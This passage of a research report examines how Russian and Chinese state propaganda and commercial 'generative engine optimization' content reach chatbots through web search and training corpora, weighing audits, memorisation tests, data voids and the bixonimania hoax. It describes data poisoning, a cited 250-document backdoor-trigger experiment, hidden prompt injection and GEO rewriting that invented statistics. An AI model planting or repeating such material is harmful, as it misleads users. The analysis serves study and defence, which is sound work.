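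The dates also suggest that the chatbots in NPR's test retrieved the stories from the web. The test ran in mid-July 2026 and used stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Even GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has crawled data only up to May, according to OpenAI. A chatbot that discussed the June monastery attack in July must have got its information from a search. NewsGuard's 2025 claims went back to April 2022, so some could already have been in the models' training data.

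Repeating the test with search off would go some way towards separating the routes, but it would leave out the effect of the question itself. An auditor would also need invented claims that nobody has ever published, as plausible as the real ones and worded the same way. Then, roughly:

*effect of search = repetition of published claims with search on − repetition of published claims with search off*

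*effect of training = repetition of published claims with search off − repetition of invented claims with search off*

Suppose a chatbot repeated 30% of published claims with search on, 12% with search off, and 10% of invented claims. Search would account for 18 percentage points, training for 2, and the chatbot's tendency to accept a premise for the remaining 10. None of the audits described here reports such a comparison.

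A researcher has run part of this test on another subject. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes his study of which candidates AI models recommend to voters, in which he reran 30 races with internet search disabled. He used the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies build products on the models. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT itself declines such requests, so an auditor would have to test the same product with and without search.

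Even a clear training effect would not show that Pravda caused it, because most of the network's articles copy text that appears elsewhere. To attribute the effect to the network, researchers would need to know which of its pages were in the training corpus. The next section discusses whether Common Crawl contains them.

### Links on Wikipedia and X

Other people's links can also spread the network's pages further. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports references to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, the short explanations that users attach to other people's posts. Some of the notes and posts that mentioned the network supported pro-Kremlin claims and others debunked them, so a count of links overstates how many people the network persuaded.

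Riddle reports that Viginum documented the systematic insertion of links to Pravda pages into Wikipedia. This suggests that somebody was adding them on purpose, though an editor who mistakes a Pravda page for an ordinary news report could add a link in good faith.

A Wikipedia dump contains the address in a link but not the text of the linked page, so the links alone would teach a model little about the network's claims. They could matter more for retrieval, because search engines often treat links from respected sites as a sign of quality, and crawlers can follow them to pages they would otherwise miss. If an editor also wrote the false claim into the article, the dump would include it.

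DFRLab also questioned ChatGPT and Gemini and found material from Pravda portals in their answers. The answers did not mention the network's links to Russia, even though they cited reports that documented those links.

### The developers' replies

OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had tested a retired model, available only through the API and not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly said the study tested its raw model, not its finished assistant. The Demos rates are therefore limited evidence about consumer chatbots, but other companies put API models into their own products, where users may not know which model they are talking to.

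A source familiar with Anthropic pointed to a team that looks for foreign influence operations. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This is consistent with bad search results causing some of the errors, though harder questions could also have led to both the errors and the state-aligned sources.

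In the replies NPR printed, only Meta mentioned training data, saying that its protections start with "filtering the data the model learns from". Microsoft said that its AI answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the questions that NPR reported to Microsoft as failures, and Google has updated some of its answers, but such fixes cover only the questions that someone has reported.

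Blocking the network's domains would cover more questions at once, but the same stories appear on many sites, so a chatbot might still find a story at the outlet Pravda copied it from.

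## Propaganda pages in Common Crawl and in model weights

Audits of chatbots examine answers, which may come from a web search rather than training data. In April 2026 DFRLab instead looked for propaganda in the material that developers train on. Its researchers counted how many of a network's pages Common Crawl had saved, then gave a language model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could supply the rest.

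### Counting pages in the archive

Anyone can query Common Crawl's index to see which pages it holds from a given website. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the rise partly to the sitemap that the site's operators publish, a directory of pages that lets a crawler find articles without following links from one to the next. Even so, Common Crawl saved only a small part of the site. The English site had published 2.4 million articles by late October 2026, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), from CheckFirst, a company that monitors the network. The archived 40,000 would be less than 2% of that, though the share was somewhat higher in November 2025, when the site was smaller.

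The 40,000 pages are a very small part of the archive. That month's crawl contains 2.29 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). If all 40,000 had been in it, they would have made up 0.0017% of it, or one page in 57,000. DFRLab's count seems to cover the whole archive, so the true share of any one crawl was probably lower.

About a third of ordinary English pages pass FineWeb's filters, and at that rate some 13,000 of the Pravda pages would pass. That is far more than the 250 documents used to plant a trigger in the experiments DFRLab cites, but those documents all trained the model to give one response to one phrase. Pravda's articles cover many subjects and compete with other text on most of them.

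DFRLab calls the total "paltry" beside the billions of pages in the archive, but expects it to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't measure this effect. To test the prediction, researchers would have to work out what share of the pages on each subject comes from the network.

Official Russian outlets account for many more pages than the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for state media websites, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets, more than from any other country except the United States and about 200 times the number of Pravda pages in the unfiltered archive. They counted a page each time a crawl saved it, and removing the repeats would roughly halve their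 whole collection. They did not count the Pravda network.

The network is still growing. CheckFirst recorded about 18,000 new articles a day in October 2026, close to the 2025 average, so the slowdown that NDR found in the German edition does not extend to the whole network.

*The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, gives a much larger but less reliable count of Pravda pages. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains he associated with the network, leaving out English text for lack of computing power. He reported nearly 2 million documents for 2024, but also 880,000 for 2020, two years before the network's big expansion. Two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so he may have counted those too. He acknowledges that some of the sites carry legitimate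 news, and he classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

Brandizzi also found 21,998 documents from these domains in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training dataset from Nvidia. That was 30 per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. He suspects that subtle propaganda is hard for filters to detect. Real newspapers on his list would produce the same pattern, because a quality filter is supposed to keep them.

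### Completing an article from its first sentence

For the second step, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights and knowledge up to December 2023. If a base model has memorised an article, the most probable continuation of its opening sentence is the rest of the article. Chatbots are harder to test this way because they have been trained, in post-training, to answer or comment instead of continuing the text.

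A long exact match is hard to explain by luck. A model with an even chance of guessing each word correctly would get 50 in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Real articles contain stock phrases that are much easier to guess, so a match is most convincing where the text contains unusual details.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Too recent to test |
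| RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's *Reliable Russian News* | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No match |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without their text | No match |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with their text | One release almost word for word, plus contact details |

The RT article promoted a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model memorised the article because Common Crawl had saved it so often.

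Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian campaign known for imitating Western news sites. The model could not complete the campaign's pages, although Common Crawl saved far more of them than copies of the RT article.

In 2024, Google's threat analysts gave the name Glassbridge to a group of Chinese public-relations firms. The firms distribute Chinese state media through websites that look like independent news outlets. These sites load their articles with scripts, which Common Crawl does not run, so it saved the pages without the articles. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any.

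The same sites also carry paid press releases, whose text loads without scripts. In one from March 2023, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertised its Iraq War documentary, *The Legacy of War*. The model reproduced this release almost word for word. When given the names of companies from other releases, it also supplied their phone numbers and web addresses.

### What a match shows

The RT result is good evidence that Llama 3.1 learned the article's wording, but not that the wording came from RT's own page. Meta removes duplicates before training, so it may have kept only one of the 17 archived copies. In that case, the model probably memorized the text because other websites had reposted it.

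The press release has the same problem, because Llama may have learned its text without training on any Glassbridge page. DFRLab illustrates the release with a page from PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends releases to many outlets at once, and Llama could have learned the text from that page or from any other site that published it. The release was also an advertisement for a real film, so the model had not memorised a falsehood.

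Failed completions are harder to interpret. DFRLab concludes that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs", but a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, and most documents are not memorised word for word. Meta's filters may have removed the *Reliable Russian News* pages, or the model may have trained on them and absorbed some of their claims, but each article appeared too seldom for it to memorise the wording. The audit does not give the number of articles tested.

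Reciting a claim also differs from asserting it. When a model receives the first sentence of an RT article, the rest of the article is the correct continuation, just as the rest of a fact-check would be if the prompt were its opening. The researchers report no test of whether the article affected the model's answers, which would require asking the model about the laboratories in neutral words and comparing it with a model trained without the article.

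The audit therefore supports a narrower conclusion than DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised". One developer's model memorised an article from a state broadcaster and a press release from another. DFRLab estimated that the model was about two generations behind the leading ones. The audit provides no evidence that any model has learned an article from the Pravda network.

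### The same test on other developers' models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a similar test on models from several developers, using Chinese state media. The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for text that closely matched articles the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or articles from an official study app.

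About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. On some political subjects, such as Communist Party plenums, the share reached 24%. Nobody has published a similar subject-by-subject count for Pravda.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Tracing state media by domain alone, as Li and colleagues did, would have missed most of this text.

Waight and colleagues then picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state material and gave five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. This rate was at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text, even though the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict. The result also weakens DFRLab's claim that the method cannot be used on chatbots, though post-training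 probably hides some of what chatbots have memorised.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports the results of repeating the test on ten models from six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models also completed state phrases more often than ordinary ones. This is better evidence than DFRLab's that the same government's wording has reached many developers' models.

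The newer models scored higher than the older ones, probably partly because the researchers had changed the test. They allowed the newer models to write up to four times as much, accepted a match anywhere in the answer, and told them to continue the text without comment. The scoring was also lenient, since a completion counted as memorised even if nearly 40% of its characters would have to change to match the original. These choices affect the comparison between state phrases and ordinary phrases much less, because each model was tested on both kinds under the same rules.

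To see whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so the articles probably influenced it more than they would a commercial model.

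For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the split was about even. State media in the training data could explain this, but Chinese text that the government had no hand in may also be more favourable to it than English text is. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive on its own.

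### Removing the pages or leaving them out

Common Crawl does not appear to have replied publicly to the DFRLab audit. Two months after the audit, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". Removing propaganda would conflict with that aim, or at least require Common Crawl to decide what counts as propaganda.

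Removing the pages may also be impractical. PPC Land reports that Skrenta, discussing news publishers who wanted their articles removed, told *The Atlantic* that the archive's file format is meant to be immutable and that "You can't delete anything from it". Common Crawl disputes other parts of the *Atlantic* article, including the accusation that it lied to publishers. If Skrenta is right about the format, the Pravda pages will stay in the crawls that already contain them.

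Meanwhile, Common Crawl is losing reputable news. In June 2026 an American trade body for digital publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and asked it to remove what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Many publishers had already blocked crawlers. Li and colleagues found that pages from editorially independent state-funded outlets fell several-fold in FineWeb's English crawls in late 2024, while pages from government-controlled outlets fell much less.

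Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by 2025. Under an older classification of the outlets, it rose from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual sequel.

Developers can leave propaganda pages out themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a multilingual model removed domains on public and custom blacklists of disinformation sites. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects. As with retrieval, a blacklist misses copies of the same stories on unlisted sites. Filtering by topic catches more of these copies but also discards honest writing on the same subjects.

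Nobody appears to have repeated DFRLab's completion test with a newer base model, and CheckFirst's November 2026 account still cites the April count. Few developers release large base models, and the training data of those models may be too old for the test. The Olmo 3 base model is public, for example, but its web data ends in December 2024, when Common Crawl had only begun to save many pages from the English Pravda site.

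Researchers could search a finished corpus for the Pravda network's domains without using a model. FineWeb covers crawls up to June 2025, and Zhang and colleagues have already searched it for pages from crawler traps. The search would show how many Pravda pages passed one widely used set of filters.

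## Topics on which little reliable text exists

The effect of the Pravda pages in an archive depends on what else people have written about the same subjects. The network's articles compete with an enormous amount of news coverage of the war in Ukraine as a whole, but they may be the only ones about a laboratory that doesn't exist. A topic or query on which little reliable text exists is called a data void, and whoever writes about it dominates the results.

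### Voids in search engines

The idea comes from research on search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Searching for its name brought up mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. Hardly anyone searched for it, so a newcomer could have put a website on the first page of results with little effort. On Bing, where Golebiewski worked, users went to the second page in fewer than 3% of searches.

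A void can also open suddenly. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, in November 2017, many people searched for the town's name, which almost nobody had searched for before. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to connect the town and the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. Within hours the claim appeared on the first page of results and in the search engine's suggested queries. *Newsweek* then attributed the claim to far-right media in a headline, but search results cut the headline off before the attribution.

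Even when a subject is well covered, a particular phrase for it may appear in few reliable sources. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he searched for "black on white crime". Hardly anyone except white supremacists used that phrase on websites, so their pages filled the results. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the results became more varied. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase. People who promote new phrases in this way create a void and fill it at the same time. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes them as building an "ecology" of content around new terms.

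### What a void does to a language model

A chatbot that searches the web has the same problem as the search engine it uses. If the only pages that match a question are planted, the model can tell the user that it found nothing reliable, or it can write its answer from the planted pages, and one page may be enough for that.

Training is different because a model seldom learns much from a single page. When a topic has little reliable text, few true passages exist to counter a false claim, but an attacker still has to repeat the planted text, as the experiment on Qwen3-8B showed.

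An invented name, like a backdoor trigger, appears nowhere in the corpus except in the planted pages. A few hundred pages about an invented subject might therefore affect a very large model as easily as a small one, though nobody appears to have tested whether this holds for beliefs.

### An audit that set grooming against data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked which of the two better explains chatbots' use of Pravda pages. Their audit appeared in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* seven months after NewsGuard reported a 33% repetition rate.

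On 22 April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran four separate copies of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five repeated very specific claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources. Every prompt also asked for an explanation and a list of sources with links.

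Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations came from just five questions.

| Claim in the question | Who chose it | Chatbot that cited Pravda | Answers citing it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azov fighters burned an effigy of Trump | NewsGuard | Grok-2 | 6 |
| A Ukrainian defence official stole $46 million | NewsGuard | Copilot | 8 |
| US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Armenia | The researchers | Copilot | 8 |
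| NATO has facilities and instructors in Odesa | The researchers | Copilot | 8 |
| The Pentagon supervises 13 such laboratories in Armenia | The researchers | Copilot | 4 |

All five are narrow claims with little or no mainstream coverage, and none of the three broad questions produced a citation to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions, and conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when a search finds nothing better.

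The pattern fits their explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 416 answers might suggest to a reader. The copies of a chatbot nearly always agreed about citing Pravda, so the audit is closer to a test of 13 questions. Five of those questions led to Pravda citations, and none of the five was among the three broad ones. If the five had been chosen at random, that would have happened about one time in five. The researchers also wrote their specific questions to match particular Pravda stories. A search engine might have returned those stories because the wording matched, even if better pages existed.

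The audit is better evidence about citations than about false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. Copilot cited Pravda 28 times and usually rejected the claim. Only four answers in the audit used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, so the other 17 false answers need another explanation. In those cases, the model may have made something up, relied on its training, or used another poor source.

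Answers that rejected a claim didn't always warn the user about the site. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one said plainly that the site was known for disinformation.

According to Alyukov and colleagues, the Copilot mode they tested was based on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT-4o. Copilot cited Pravda 28 times, while ChatGPT-4o never did. Microsoft may have adjusted the model, but the difference probably comes from how each company's system searches and chooses its sources, rather than from Pravda articles in GPT-4o's training data.

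### What the researchers could not rule out

Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. It covers a small set of pro-Kremlin claims and four chatbots, and they acknowledge that other versions of the chatbots may behave differently. In a smaller UK test, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of answers and Grok-2 in none.

They also cannot rule out hallucination, in which a model invents an answer. They think it is unlikely, partly because several chatbots gave the same wrong answer to the same question. This argument is weak for yes-or-no questions, because any two chatbots that wrongly answer yes give the same wrong answer.

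The timing may also have lowered the results. NewsGuard had published its report a month earlier, and journalists had written about it. Three of NewsGuard's five questions produced no Pravda citations in April, including the one about Zelenskyy banning Truth Social. NewsGuard's own debunking may have supplied the reliable text that those topics had lacked.

### Can both explanations be true?

NewsGuard could reply that campaigns look for voids. Riddle argues similarly that propaganda does best where reliable information is missing, so the audit doesn't contradict NewsGuard's broader finding. Golebiewski and boyd had already described manipulators who sought out voids.

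Alyukov and colleagues consider this possibility but argue that a network targeting voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

I don't think this settles the matter, because a publisher can fill voids without aiming at them. Pravda publishes thousands of articles a day, and some will inevitably cover topics nobody else has. A made-up story also creates a new void. No journalist had a reason to write that the Pentagon did not run 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia until somebody claimed that it did.

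The audit does provide evidence against a stronger version of the grooming theory, in which sheer volume pushes aside good coverage of well-known subjects. But it could not have detected every effect of training, because the researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, and a model that had learned a claim in training would not necessarily cite a source for it.

### Questions that ask for one side

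The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a different test in 2025, reported in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five aspects of the war in Ukraine. It asked about each aspect neutrally, then in a way that assumed a pro-Russian view, then in a "malicious" form that demanded evidence for that view. It asked every question in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which gave 300 answers.

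About 18% of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as RT or a site linked to Russian intelligence. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok's rate hardly changed with the wording, and Gemini sometimes refused to answer.

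These rates count citations, and an answer can cite RT to contradict it. Some citations are also hard to avoid. One malicious question asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks, and a chatbot that tries to comply will find few sources outside Russia.

ISD suggests that data voids might explain why some topics produced more Russian sources than others. Grok cited Russian sources in 40% of its answers on Ukraine's military recruitment (six of 15) and in none of its answers on war crimes or refugees. Recruitment is not an obscure subject, so any void probably lay in how the questions were phrased. A question that assumes one side's view uses that side's vocabulary, so the search returns that side's pages, as Roof's did.

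Only two links in ISD's test led to Pravda sites. This agrees with the Harvard audit, since ISD asked about broad subjects, not individual Pravda stories.

### A disease that nobody had

Real propaganda is hard to use as a test because a false claim usually resembles other text, some of it true. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided this problem by inventing a disease, bixonimania, which she described as sore, discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

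Her team planted only two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. The preprints contained many warnings that they were fake. One stated that the entire paper was made up, and the credits included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

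In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease and others from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. A chatbot asked about an unknown name might invent a definition, but the name bixonimania gives no hint of blue light, so that detail must have come from the planted text or the question.

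Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text passes through Common Crawl into a model, but the dates suggest that Copilot found the disease by searching the web. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, dates the Copilot answer to 13 April 2024, a few weeks after she invented the disease. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both are right, Copilot answered before either preprint existed and must have relied on the blog posts. Developers take months to turn new web pages into a released model, so the posts were almost certainly too recent to be in its training data.

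Chatbots' answers also depended on how users asked. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then reached bixonimania after the user had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The real diagnoses came first because many reliable pages describe red eyelids, but anyone who searched for bixonimania by name found only the hoax because no reliable page mentioned it.

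Researchers then cited a preprint in an article in the medical journal *Cureus*, which made the lack of reliable text about the disease harder to notice. Until the journal retracted the article, a chatbot checking the disease against the medical literature would have found a peer-reviewed paper that mentioned it.

By spring 2026 the answers had changed. Straight Arrow News, citing *Nature*, reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, still described an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described the condition as probably made up or fringe. News coverage of the hoax has since supplied the reliable text that was missing, and a search for the name now finds mostly articles explaining that the condition is fake.

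### Why smaller languages are more exposed

A subject can be well covered in English but barely covered in Latvian. Suppose reliable outlets have published 2,000 pages about an event in English and ten in Latvian, and a campaign publishes 20 false pages in each language. By the rule from the section on false beliefs, *F / (F + T)*, the chance of a false answer is about 1% in English and 67% in Latvian. These numbers are invented, but a campaign could realistically publish as much in Latvian as in English, because with machine translation, publishing in a twentieth language costs nearly as little as publishing in the first.

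Smaller languages also have fewer newsrooms and fact-checkers to write corrections. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to alter just before a snapshot, and state media supply a far larger share of Uyghur pages than of English pages in open corpora. The Social Design Agency in Moscow chose Armenian for one of its copied encyclopedias.

Text in other languages can partly fill the gap. A multilingual model may learn a fact from English text and state it in Latvian, and a search may return English pages for a question in another language. But this can also spread a planted page. When ISD asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, each answer cited the same English RT article, reposted on an Azerbaijani site.

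Direct evidence on small languages is scarce. ISD found little difference between languages, with Russian sources in 12 of 60 answers for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for French and German, but all four are large languages with many news outlets. Kamińska and Klynina (2026) isolated the effect of language better in *Friend or Foe?* by questioning four open models built on the same base model about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Their title calls language an "ideological switch". Russian is also a large language, however, and its problem is that one government controls much of what its media publish.

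Some developers already try to keep false pages out of their training data. The blacklist described in *TildeOpen LLM* covers the Pravda network's domains in every language, along with other sites under EU sanctions. However, filtering does not add reliable text on topics that have little of it.

### Which systems fail together

Developers who use different archives, filters and search engines can still have the same gaps in their data, because none of them can collect reliable text that nobody has written. These gaps are therefore a likelier source of shared errors than most weaknesses discussed so far. Claude and Mistral repeated Kremlin-aligned claims at almost identical rates in the Global Disinformation Index's test, which used topics with little mainstream coverage. Chatbots from three companies treated bixonimania as real within weeks, but Copilot uses OpenAI's models, so these were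 not three independent failures.

Chatbots don't always give the same answer when reliable text is scarce. In the Harvard audit, no question led two different chatbots to cite Pravda. Copilot cited it in all eight answers about the stolen $46 million, and the other three chatbots never did. A developer can avoid relying on such a source by ranking sources differently, blocking a domain or having the chatbot say that it found nothing reliable.

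A correction helps a chatbot that searches the web as soon as the search engine finds it, but a training corpus crawled before the correction still lacks it. Dolma 3's web pages end in December 2024, before most of the coverage exposing bixonimania as an invented disease, so any mention of it there probably treats it as real. Anyone could check this by searching the corpus and asking the Olmo 3 base model about the disease.

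Golebiewski and boyd argued that somebody has to publish good material to close a void, because new bad pages would replace any that were deleted. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to publish such material in advance. They also suggest that search engines share their warnings about poorly covered queries with chatbots. Nobody can write in advance about every claim that a propagandist might invent, so the warnings seem more practical. A developer could also have its chatbot tell users when all the pages it found trace back to one source.

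ISD recommends that AI companies build a shared list of state-attributed sources to block or label. This would be cheaper than each company compiling its own, but a site missing from the list would get past all of them. Sharing is an advantage when the source is a reliable article, since any company's chatbot can use it if it searches the web.

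## Commercial content written to be repeated by chatbots

Companies have a more ordinary reason than propagandists to influence chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a good fitness tracker may buy the first one it names without looking at any search results. A trade has grown up around getting products into such answers. It is called generative engine optimization (GEO), and it involves writing or placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it.

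The older trade of search engine optimization (SEO) tries to move a page up a list of links. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists the usual SEO methods as keywords, links from other sites and website structure. A chatbot writes one answer from several pages, so a GEO seller needs it to find the client's page and use it in the answer.

Some sellers rewrite the client's own website, while others publish text about the client across the web. CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, reports that some providers publish large volumes of promotional articles on major online platforms for paying companies. The Chinese outlet 数据猿 describes the same arrangement in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, with the client's keywords worked into every article.

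A company that explains its product more clearly, or publishes a real test result, helps both the chatbot and the buyer. Text is deceptive when it misleads people about a fact or about who wrote it, as with an invented test result or a paid article presented as an independent review. Researchers tend to draw a different line. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* contrasts rewriting for legitimate visibility with adversarial text such as prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model inside a page. A test for adversarial text would miss a false claim written in ordinary prose.

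### The experiment that named the practice

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and measured which changes to a page helped. The researchers collected 10,000 queries from nine sources, including real Google and Bing searches, Oxford essay questions and questions written by GPT-4. For each query, they saved the text of Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer that cited them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model alter it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

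Their main measure counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives less weight to later sentences:

*visibility = sum of (words in each citing sentence × e^(−position of the sentence ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer*

Only about 37% of the length of an answer's last sentence counts toward the score. The researchers scaled the scores so that those of all the sources in an answer added up to 100. An unaltered page scored 19.3, close to the 20 that each of five equal sources would get.

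| Change to the page | Score | Change from 19.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Add keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% |

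Adding keywords, a staple of SEO, lowered the score. The researchers repeated part of the test on Perplexity, where quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, about 21%. The paper's advertised gain of "up to 40%" came from the best method on the researchers' own system, which ran on a model that is now long out of date.

The gain also applies only to pages that the search has already found. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed in this way. For the owner of a website, the quantity that matters is roughly

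*chance that the chatbot retrieves the page × the page's share of the answer once retrieved*

If a chatbot retrieves a page for 2% of the relevant questions, adding quotations to the page would raise its average share of the answers from about 0.4% to 0.5%.

Some of the alterations also may not be honest marketing. In one example, the rewriting model credited a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. In another, it added a claim of a "staggering" 70% increase in the use of robots. Aggarwal and colleagues write that their methods add no substantial new information, but a statistic is new information. They describe no check in the main text that the added statistics were true, so a seller who used this method carelessly could publish invented evidence.

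Later researchers used software to search for the best way to rewrite a page. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduces AutoGEO, which identifies the kinds of text a model favors and turns them into rules for rewriting. On three sets of queries, it beat earlier methods and adversarial text without making the answers less useful. If that holds outside the laboratory, sellers have little reason to hide instructions in their pages, since better writing works at least as well.

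*E-GEO* (2025) tested online shopping queries on five generative engines, which are systems that search and then write an answer. Its optimiser found one rewriting strategy that worked across the queries, the products and all five engines, so a seller may not need a different page for each developer's chatbot. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning about questionable content to the engine's instructions, openly manipulative text became a disadvantage and the optimiser shifted towards plainer prose. The warning would do less against a false statement already written in plain prose.

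### A hot-dog contest in South Dakota

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how little text it takes to get chatbots to repeat a claim. He wrote an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their hot dog eating and put himself first. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist.

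Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews above Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Gemini copied the text almost word for word from his site. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo says Claude may have been slower to find the page. The same page therefore misled products from two of the three developers.

A page that appears in a chatbot's answers the day after it is published almost certainly got there through a search. Gizmodo instead attributes the result to companies scraping the web and feeding it into their models without vetting.

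Germain had chosen a data void, since almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked herself first, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mainly credits the BBC's report on the test and a few blog posts, which had repeated his claim while calling it false. The coverage that exposed the claim may have helped keep it in the chatbot's answers for a while.

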